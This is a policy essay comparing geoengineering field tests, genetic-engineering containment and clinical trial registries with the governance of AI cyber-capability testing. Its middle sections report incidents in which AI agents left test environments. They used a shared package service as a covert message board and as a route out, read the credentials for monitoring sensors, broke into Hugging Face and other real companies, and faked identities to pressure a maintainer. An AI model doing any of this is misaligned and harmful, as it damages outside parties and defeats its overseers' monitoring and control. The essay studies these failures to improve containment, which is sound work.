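The US National Academies wanted permits and impact assessments for deliberate outdoor releases. They would consider a release only if laboratory work, models and natural events such as volcanic eruptions could not supply the data, and they wanted each experiment to emit significantly less material than activities people already accept, such as fireworks or commercial flights. American law required much less. Under the Weather Modification Reporting Act, anyone trying to change the atmosphere artificially had to file a report but did not need a permit, and indoor experiments needed neither notice nor approval.

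### Whether a small test can measure the climate's response

Thresholds help only if a test small enough to be allowed can also answer decision-makers' question. Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that such a test cannot show how the climate would respond. One of their reasons is that engineers can test on a small scale how to produce droplets in the stratosphere, but during a continuing deployment new material would enter an existing cloud of particles and make some of them grow. Larger particles reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out sooner, so their growth determines how much material a given amount of cooling would require. Scientists would need an existing cloud to observe this growth, and nobody can keep such a cloud in one place.

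Their other reason is that temperature and rainfall vary so much from year to year that the effect of a weak intervention would be indistinguishable from natural fluctuations. Robock and colleagues concluded that scientists would need a large intervention lasting about a decade to detect the climate's response, and that this would amount to full deployment and could affect food production for very large numbers of people.

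Advocates of research reply that a field test can be useful without measuring the climate. In the National Academies' research plan, scientists would use models to predict the large-scale response and check the models against the cooling that follows volcanic eruptions. Small outdoor tests would then examine processes that the models handle badly. For example, plumes of rocket exhaust can hold together in the stratosphere for weeks or longer, while many climate models immediately spread the material across a large grid cell. Releasing a few kilograms of particles could help correct this kind of error without affecting the weather anywhere.

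This is a good defence of small tests, but it does not answer Robock's point about the climate. An eruption injects its gas all at once, so it is an imperfect guide to a cloud that aircraft would replenish for decades. The academies are even less confident about brightening marine clouds, where the models could not establish how well the method works. Parson and Keith set their upper limit at about the level where a global climate response becomes barely detectable, so their moratorium would forbid the tests that could measure that response.

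A government deciding to deploy would therefore rely partly on predictions, and its first years of deployment would also serve as the missing experiment. The academies concede that some field tests of proposed equipment "could effectively be viewed as deployment". A government could also start with a small intervention and enlarge it while watching the results, in which case research might have no clear end.

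### Whether research prepares deployment

McLaren and Corry object to separating research from deployment, even for physically harmless tests. In their view, most proposals regulate the effects of an experiment but ignore the effects of the knowledge it produces. They argue that research shapes later decisions by settling which technologies people imagine, creating groups of experts and supporters, establishing informal rules before governments have agreed on any, and changing what countries expect of one another.

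According to McLaren and Corry, putting particles in the stratosphere became the standard method for researchers to study partly because modellers could represent it with simple assumptions, and each new study then built on earlier ones. Yet the method had performed badly in comparisons where experts and other interested parties chose and weighted the criteria. Most of this research was done on computers, so limits on outdoor releases would not have affected it. McLaren and Corry argue that if studies like these narrow the choices before a government makes one, rules that begin at deployment will come too late.

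They therefore call for an international system covering modelling and social science as well as field experiments, and favour a voluntary moratorium until it exists, though they admit that this is implausible. Gardiner and Fragnière, whose "Tollgate Principles" they discuss, go further in one respect by asking legitimate representative institutions to judge the research's aims and methods, whereas most proposals cover only its impacts.

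In *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance* (Parson, Corbett and colleagues, 2021), Parson argues that nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism by which small experiments would lock the world into deployment. He rejects a popular comparison with the contest between VHS and Betamax video formats. He doesn't claim certainty, but he expects that programmes with regular break-points, where someone reassesses whether to continue, could control the danger of lock-in. He also warns that banning research would not remove the option of deployment. About a dozen states could probably already do solar geoengineering badly, and in an emergency one might try it without knowing the risks.

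Other replies concern how restrictions would change researchers' behaviour. McLaren and Corry cite Reynolds's 2019 review of governance proposals for the argument that a moratorium would cause adverse selection, because responsible scientists would comply and reckless ones would carry on. They also cite Lin's warning that researchers would disguise the purpose of their work, and Morgan and colleagues' fear that even a national requirement to give notice would drive research abroad.

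No country has yet deployed solar geoengineering at a scale meant to change the climate, so it is hard to say who is right about lock-in. Parson's reply is strongest against the idea that one small test leads automatically to the next, since several research teams have planned tests and then stopped. It is weaker against McLaren and Corry's broader claim, which does not depend on outdoor tests. The National Academies take that claim seriously and warn that early decisions may create momentum and that a programme could build up a community with an interest in deployment. Break-points would help only if somebody without that interest decides whether to continue.

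### What happened to the experiments

The British SPICE project planned to pump water up a long hose to a balloon about a kilometre high and spray it out, to test equipment that might one day deliver particles. The test's environmental effect would have been negligible, but its funders imposed a "stage-gate", a checkpoint where an independent panel reviewed the researchers' answers on risk, public opinion and social consequences before the test could begin. The team held discussions with members of the public, but the panel found gaps in its treatment of social and ethical questions. Undisclosed patents on the technology then came to light, and the team cancelled the outdoor test in 2012.

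Afterwards, key participants in SPICE concluded that no threshold, however defined, would persuade the public that research below it deserved no scrutiny. This is a problem for Parson and Keith, because spraying water from a hose would have fallen below almost any limit on size. People had asked what the research was for and who stood to profit from it, neither of which can be learned by measuring radiative forcing.

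Harvard's SCoPEx project met similar resistance. Its scientists wanted to release one or two kilograms of particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure the effects on the surrounding air. About five years after first proposing the experiment, the team arranged for an independent advisory committee and put the experiment on hold pending its approval. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a flight meant only to test the equipment, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

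Experiments that attracted less attention went ahead more easily. McLaren and Corry describe a Russian experiment in 2009 that spread particles from a helicopter, and an American one in 2011 that used artificial smoke to study how ships' exhaust changes clouds. The researchers in both cases largely ignored the social questions and faced little scrutiny, most of it afterwards and from other scientists. These cases may give scientists reason to fear that openness will get an experiment cancelled. But Australian researchers published their plans and consulted local groups, including indigenous owners, and were still able to test cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef in 2020. They had the advantage of specific rules for research in the marine park and a local purpose that people could easily understand.

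The clearest example of a project that escaped control was in ocean fertilisation. In 2012 a venture funded by a Haida village spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, west of British Columbia, hoping to revive salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. According to Parson and Keith, the project lacked adequate measurements and controls and apparently went ahead without the knowledge of the Canadian authorities, yet broke no international law. It also avoided the review a research funder would have required, because its money came from people expecting practical benefits. Keith told Climate Central that it was "an experiment without controls, run without scientific organization".

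Governments had already tried to set limits through two non-binding measures. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for a moratorium on geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small studies in controlled settings. Meanwhile, the countries that regulate dumping at sea had adopted a framework for assessing whether ocean fertilisation projects are genuinely scientific and how they would affect the environment.

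In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, the stricter of the two global treaties on dumping at sea, agreed to make such limits binding. Under their amendment, a country may not allow anyone to place material in the sea for a listed type of marine geoengineering unless the list provides for a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only type listed so far, and a project can get a permit only if the authorities assess it as legitimate scientific research. The Haida project would probably have failed that assessment, because it had poor controls and its organisers hoped to sell carbon credits. But the amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the parties accept it, and then only for those that accepted it. By early 2025 about six of more than 50 had done so, and it was still not in force.

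No comparable treaty covers the stratosphere, where private companies have become more active. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker*, a public list of past and planned tests, includes the American company Make Sunsets, which releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". SRM360 classes the company's launches as non-scientific. They release far less gas than Parson and Keith's lower limit, so a limit on size would treat them as small tests, even though they are a form of deployment that the company presents as real cooling for paying customers.

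Another company on the list, the Israeli-American start-up Stardust, plans a test whose purpose SRM360 lists as undisclosed. Stardust raised $60 million in October 2025, more than the entire SCoPEx budget and enough to operate without research grants. A briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) reports this investment alongside a British public programme worth £56.8 million. It finds that the field still has no comprehensive framework, and notes that the UN Environment Assembly discussed the subject without reaching agreement. The academies' idea of enforcing a code through grants looks much weaker when a company can raise this much elsewhere.

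### What carries over to AI

Parson and Keith's thresholds are useful mainly because a regulator can apply them before the test. A balloon can release no more particles than it carries, and the particles spread out and eventually fall. The amount on board therefore sets an upper limit on the effect, even if a scientist has misunderstood the chemistry.

A software test has no such limit, because an agent's effects do not depend on how much computing power the tester planned to use. A regulator who judged OpenAI's test by its intended reach would not have foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers can measure the computing power used to train a model, but that figure is a better guide to the model's likely abilities than to what one test will affect.

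Robock's objection applies only partly to AI. One successful intrusion into a realistic copy of a network shows that a model can break in, so the developer doesn't need to attack thousands of real networks. In this respect AI is easier to test safely than the climate. But a small test cannot show how millions of users will behave, or what happens when many agents interact across an economy. Developers may have to learn these things from a gradual release, as a government might have to learn from the first years of deploying particles.

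The claim that research prepares deployment is stronger for AI. A government would still need aircraft, a supply of material and the political will to continue for decades after a successful balloon experiment, whereas a developer that completes a successful capability test already has the model, and its staff can start using it the same day. A test can also show engineers which weaknesses to fix, so research meant to measure a dangerous ability may help to improve it. Break-points are harder to build into a company racing its competitors than into a slow public programme, and the company's managers, who decide whether to continue, usually have a financial interest in the decision.

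Outsiders would also notice the deployment of solar geoengineering much sooner than a company's internal deployment of an AI model. The National Academies expect that existing sensors would detect a climate-altering release of particles within weeks to months. Satellites cannot detect that a company has started using an unreleased model for its own research, so a ban on large-scale use of AI models before approval would depend far more on records and inspections.

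The experience with codes and permits transfers to AI better than the numbers do. Grant conditions would have little effect on frontier developers, which raise their own money as Stardust does, but a legal permit requirement could apply to them however they are funded. A regulator could issue a general permit for routine tests in environments that meet a fixed standard, and require a specific permit before a developer gives a model with weakened safeguards access to the live internet. Since nobody can measure such a test in advance, the permit would have to depend on what the environment physically and technically prevents the model from reaching, and on the developer's preparations in case it escapes.

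## Keeping a capability test contained

Genetic engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, usually a bacterium. Bacteria multiply, so a small escape from a laboratory could do as much harm as a large one, and nobody knew which of the new combinations were dangerous. In 1974 several leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to agree on terms for resuming the work.

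### Matching containment to the hazard

The participants decided that researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment and make it as strict as the estimated risk required. Some barriers were physical, such as filtered cabinets and sealed rooms. Others were biological, such as using bacteria so weak that they would probably die if they escaped the laboratory. For a few experiments, including some with DNA from very dangerous germs, the participants considered no existing laboratory safe enough and advised against doing them.

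In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of American biology, turned this agreement into guidelines. In the current version, researchers start with the organism's risk group, from 1 (not known to make healthy adults ill) to 4 (likely to cause serious disease that doctors usually cannot treat). They adjust this rating for what they plan to do with the organism to get one of four containment levels. The lowest allows work at an open bench, and the highest requires airtight suits or cabinets in a sealed part of the building. A biosafety committee at each institution reviews the plans. The most hazardous experiments also need federal approval, while many of the safest are exempt. The guidelines bind only institutions that take NIH money for this kind of research, the same weakness that grant conditions have in geoengineering.

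The EU has regulated genetically modified organisms under two separate laws since 1990. One, now Directive 2009/41/EC, governs the "contained use" of modified micro-organisms, which means work behind specific barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The other, now Directive 2001/18/EC, governs "deliberate release", where no such barriers exist. A company that grows modified bacteria in steel tanks to make an enzyme comes under the first law, even though it sells the product. Planting a few modified potatoes in an open field counts as release, even if the purpose is scientific, and the botanist needs the authorities' consent first.

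Contained use has four classes. In the lowest, the user can start work after notifying the authorities about the premises, while the two highest require consent. A user who is unsure which class applies must take the stricter precautions unless there is sufficient evidence that milder ones are enough and the authorities agree.

If AI law used this distinction, a sealed capability test and the same test with live internet access would fall under different rules, even if the same staff ran both for the same reason. The American definitions of deployment treat the two alike.

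In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) suggests that AI which is easy to obtain but potentially very harmful might be governed by a system like the one for genetic engineering. He also warns that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has an airlock, but the boundary of a test network consists largely of software settings, which an engineer can change in a minute without anyone noticing. An AI agent may also search for a way out when its work goes badly, which a bacterium does not do.

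The biological barrier also has no good equivalent in AI testing. The nearest thing to a weakened bacterium is a model with all its safeguards on, and testers often switch those off. Safety then depends almost entirely on isolating the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such tests as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

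### Planning and running a contained test

Somebody has to rate the hazard of a test before it runs. As in biology, the rating should cover both the agent and the procedure: what the model can probably do, which safeguards the testers have removed, how many copies will run and for how long, and what they can reach. Testers can easily underrate a test if they look only at the target. Anthropic's targets were invented companies, and it now accepts that a capable agent is a threat even in an environment that holds nothing sensitive.

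The rating has to be based on a forecast, because the test is meant to find out what the model can do. The European rule for doubtful cases would put an unfamiliar model in the stricter class until evidence justified a lower one, but many harmless runs would then need expensive precautions. Ratings also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had judged live internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits in its *Incident Report* that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

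Next, the testers need to tell both the agent and the staff who will watch the run which machines, accounts and methods the agent may use, and whether it may contact people. Stating these limits takes almost no effort, but it can make a test less realistic, since a criminal would not respect them. Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept its models off the internet. Testers still need a barrier, though. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that called its own attack on the outside company "arguably unauthorized" and still leaned towards continuing.

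The scope has to leave the agent a way to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, ExploitGym. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although others exceeded the scope even when they had everything they needed. Testers can check that each task has a permitted solution, or reward an agent for reporting that it is stuck. Dropping every task that no model has solved would be a mistake, because those tasks reveal a new level of ability.

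Someone who did not build the test environment should try to get out of it, checking every path to the outside, including paths through shared services. The check should be repeated whenever the configuration changes. If an outside firm runs the test, both the firm and the developer should see the result. Such a check finds paths left open by mistake, but it is less reliable against unknown flaws. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment before its agents got out. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, so that one remains if the other fails.

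Isolation reduces a test's realism more than any other precaution. Real attackers download tools and look things up, and AISI allowed internet access so that its tests would show what a capable human attacker could do. A sealed test may underestimate a model, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Testers can compromise by storing needed software inside the environment, supplying saved copies of web pages, or allowing connections only to approved addresses. But each compromise adds something that can fail. OpenAI had set up an internal service to supply software packages, partly to reduce direct contact with the outside, and its agents reached the internet through that service.

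The National Academies would treat outdoor releases of particles as a last resort, and testers could treat live internet access the same way. Testers could run a sealed version of the test first, and open a connection only if the result left a question that mattered for a decision about the model.

Staff and automated tools have to watch the agents while they run. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can scan this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal coding this way, but not the July evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

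Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, and a sensitive monitor raises many false alarms. The monitor must also run where the agents cannot interfere with it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

Staff also need to know beforehand which events end a run. These might include contact with any system outside the scope, communication between agents that should be working separately, or a loss of monitoring. This is harder to decide during an expensive run, because there are always reasons to continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will sometimes interrupt a good run and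 lose data. Half an hour may still be too long. One of Anthropic's models put harmful software on a public site, and it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

One person on every shift needs the authority to stop the run without asking anyone, and someone must be responsible for approving a restart. Neither should have a deadline that depends on the results. American biosafety committees address similar conflicts of interest partly by including at least two members from outside the institution. Occasionally someone will stop a run unnecessarily, which may delay a product launch. When a partner firm runs the test, the contract should give both sides the power to stop it.

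Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call for better ways to confine agents and to intervene while they run. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods. They were describing AI incidents in general, and most of the testing failures were not yet public when the statement appeared in July 2026. Details made public since then mostly support their claims.

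### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI assumed its environment kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It ran both the environment and the evaluation, so it alone was responsible for containment. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, during a training run. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

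On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. The security team then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its agents until 20 July, when it was following up another alert.

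The new flaws that the agents found in July would have been hard to foresee, but the decision to restart is harder to excuse. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Other staff had identified the board a week earlier, and a different team had seen it in May, but no rule required them to tell the people deciding whether to resume. This account comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing the decisions.

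Afterwards OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights and removed the package service from the test environment. It now requires monitoring for any test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. It also found the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. Using that setup would be an easy precaution for some tests, but those tests would partly measure the product instead of the model's full ability.

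### One testing partner, several developers

Irregular, a security firm, builds and runs cyber tests for AI developers. In its exercises for Anthropic, a model had to break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. The two firms had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the machines were online without either firm knowing.

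Anthropic started looking for such failures on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six, across three incidents, in which a model broke into real organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the invented target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published the harmful software that ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

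The false statement about internet access made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models reacted differently to evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped after working out that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees a possible sign of progress in newer models but cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish it.

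Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, so six runs out of that total also does not measure how often a model with such a connection will attack somebody.

The earliest incidents date from April, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic names several ordinary precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every internet path beforehand, watching the logs live and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. It halted all cyber evaluations on the first day of its review and promised continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on vendors. Although the error was shared, Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

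Meta had a similar accident. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, for The Information, that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company and changed its internal systems after an error in setting up the test environment. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), which attributes the model's internet access to a mistake by Irregular.

Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during tests by Irregular in May, but the case did not come to light until September. As in Anthropic's case, one of the invented targets had a real namesake, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that it did not need to announce the matter, because Gemini had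 stopped each time before doing further damage and the safety checks had worked as intended. That view is generous, because Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and it stopped because of its own behaviour. The test environment was supposed to keep it from reaching those companies at all.

Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July and has since fixed every known problem. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's review may well have exposed the fault for the others too. Google says Irregular has changed its testing processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Some press reports include OpenAI among the developers affected through Irregular, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face started from OpenAI's own environment.

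### The UK institute's open connection

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It chose to give the agents live internet access. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's own systems, but to protect everyone else's, AISI relied on the agents to use the connection only for downloading tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

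Ten runs out of 122 is a much higher share than Anthropic found, but one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and the two sets of tests differed too much to compare. AISI's figures are better evidence that an agent can do this without being told to deceive anyone than of how often it will.

AISI was responsible for the set-up. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, and is now introducing some. It is also building finer network controls and checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Its staff will have to justify internet access, which used to be the default in these tests.

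### Mistakes, circumvention and the research exemption

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. The difference matters for a research exemption that depends on containment.

A configuration error is easier for a lawmaker to address. The exemption could require a record that someone independent had checked the isolation before the run. Without that record, the test would count as uncontained, whatever the developer had believed or told the model. This would probably have been enough in Irregular's case, since trying to load any web page from inside the environment would have revealed the connection. The check takes little work compared with the test, and an inspector can confirm afterwards that it was done.

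A developer with a perfect record may still harm someone if a model gets around a well-designed barrier. The exemption must therefore require a second barrier in case the first fails, along with live monitoring and a person with the power to stop the run. It should also lapse as soon as anyone sees an agent outside its limits, and return only after an independent check. The model would move to a stricter class, since its original rating did not account for what the developer now knows. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have lost its exemption in late May. Its environment may have been sound by the standards of early spring, but by 7 July its staff had ample evidence that agents could get around it.

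A rule like this gives staff a reason not to look for breaches, because finding one would halt their work. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by tying the suspension to the automated alert instead of an employee's report, and by keeping the suspension short for developers who stop at once.

The two kinds of failure also overlap. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, but concedes that the distinction is not sharp. Opus 4.7, for example, kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws, but a shared service with an outside connection helped them, as did missing monitors. The difference hardly matters to the company whose systems an agent has entered, so duties towards outsiders, such as paying for the damage, should be the same in both cases.

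AISI's test would not qualify for an exemption based on containment. Under the logic of the European biology laws, it was a deliberate release, and even a public body with an excellent purpose would have needed consent. Requiring consent could slow down evaluators who find dangers before the public encounters them, and AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters have been common practice in its field. Consent need not take long, however, if a general permit sets the conditions in advance, such as a list of addresses the agents may contact and live monitoring of every run. AISI has since adopted much of this voluntarily.

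The contained-use directive also requires users to notify the authorities of their premises before working there for the first time, a rule that would suit AI tests. A regulator could inspect a firm like Irregular once and protect every developer that tests its models there. But if the inspector missed a fault, it would affect all of them, as Irregular's did, so each developer should still check the connection before its own run.

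## What registries in medicine and other fields have achieved

A regulator can't inspect a test environment or stop an unsafe run without knowing that someone is planning a test. A registry is meant to provide that information, and it also lets outsiders compare what researchers did with what they said they would do. Medicine has by far the best data on whether registries work.

### Missing and altered results in clinical trials

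For most of the twentieth century, a company or university could run a clinical trial and keep the result to itself. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes how GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 for suppressing evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding results that linked a group of painkillers, including Merck's Vioxx, to heart disease. Doctors who had read only the published trials would have thought these drugs safer than they were.

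Researchers can also mislead readers with a trial they do publish. Suppose a team testing a useless heart drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, such as deaths, blood pressure and weight. By the usual standard, each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by accident, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The team can then claim that it had meant to study that outcome all along. If the team has to publicly record its primary outcome beforehand (the result by which readers should judge the trial), anyone can spot the switch.

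In 1997 the US Congress ordered the creation of a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials of treatments for serious diseases. Compliance was incomplete, so from 2005 the editors of leading medical journals considered a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. According to the National Academies, the journals' requirement also led other countries to set up registries.

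The journals' rule did not force anyone to publish. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* notes that investigators found selective reporting even among registered trials. In 2007 Congress therefore required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the last measurement for the primary outcome. Sponsors disagreed about which trials the law covered until detailed regulations came into force in 2017. Under those regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with missing results.

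### What registration did to the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that registration changes results. It covers trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012, and includes only large trials, defined as those with direct costs above $500,000 a year. Scientists publish nearly all trials of this size, so unpublished failures were unlikely to distort the comparison.

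Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publication, and none of the earlier teams had. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but factors other than registration could also explain it.

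Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. About the same share of later trials used a placebo (64 per cent, against 60 per cent earlier), so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. They also doubt that drug companies had run out of good ideas, since the FDA had already approved all the treatments tested. But they accept that better routine care may have made it harder for new treatments to show an extra benefit. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside scientists had initiated most of the earlier ones.

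About half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without saving lives, but only four of the later ones did. This difference does not explain the fall, because among trials whose primary outcome was death or a serious event such as a stroke, the number showing a benefit still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

Trial size is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials and found that only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The very large trials also tended to have less favourable results than earlier, smaller trials. If the later NHLBI trials enrolled more patients, some of the fall could have happened without any registry.

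The timing of registration is another weakness. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether a team had registered before publication, a looser standard than registering before enrolling the first patient. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress ordered the registry, so some of these teams must have registered years after they started. Their registry entries could reveal changes to the primary outcome made after registration, but not earlier ones.

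The best evidence that registration had an effect comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main result afterwards, the share of positive trials might have been about the same as before 2000. The teams therefore had an opportunity to mislead, but this doesn't show that they would have taken it.

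Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot establish cause. Their sample has no unregistered trials from the same years as the registered ones, so it cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Registration probably explains part of the 49-point drop, since it removes a known way of producing false successes, but the full drop is not an estimate of its effect.

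### How many sponsors report on time

The 2007 law is easier to evaluate because the registry shows who has complied. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole database, which held 316,342 trials in September 2019. They wrote software to identify the trials that were legally due to report under the 2017 regulations. After they excluded trials whose status was unclear or whose sponsor had permission to delay, 4,209 remained.

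Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of the trials (40.9 per cent) on time and for 2,686 (63.8 per cent) on time or late. The monthly figures had not improved since July 2018. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors. Sponsors with many registered trials also did far better than those with few. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4 per cent of its own trials on time.

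Without the US law, sponsors might have reported much less. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 these universities had 1,468 completed trials in the American registry without results, about 90 per cent of those due by the study's standard. The law covered only four of the 1,468. The gap between the roughly 10 per cent reported here and the 64 per cent reported under the law suggests that even a poorly enforced duty has some effect. But universities report less than companies everywhere, so part of the gap has other causes.

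Results missing from a registry also aren't always hidden. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Only 46 per cent had results in the registry, but 81 per cent had results public somewhere within five years, mostly in journals. Journals published at least 52 of the trials despite their rule requiring advance registration, since 750 appeared as articles and only 698 had been registered in advance.

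BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* covers a more recent FDA analysis, in which 29.6 per cent of the trials subject to the law had no results. The comparable figure from DeVito and colleagues is the 36 per cent never reported, because the FDA's figure does not count late results as missing. The two counts use different definitions, so reporting may have improved by less than the difference between them, or not at all.

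### Fines that did not come

DeVito and colleagues calculated that strict enforcement of the 2017 regulations could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement. When they asked the FDA in 2018, it replied that it wanted to achieve "voluntary compliance" without legal action.

The FDA has slowly become more active since then. It did not issue its first public notice of noncompliance, the formal step before a fine, until 2021. By April 2026 it had issued 8 of these notices and had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the agency's enforcement sporadic. A campaign group petitioned the FDA to publish the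 warnings and impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA agreed to publish the warnings but denied the request to impose fines, citing its discretion.

In April 2026 the FDA announced that it had reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report trial results, and complained that they often fail to disclose negative ones. The letters again asked for voluntary compliance. In October it sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The agency does not appear to have fined any of the recipients.

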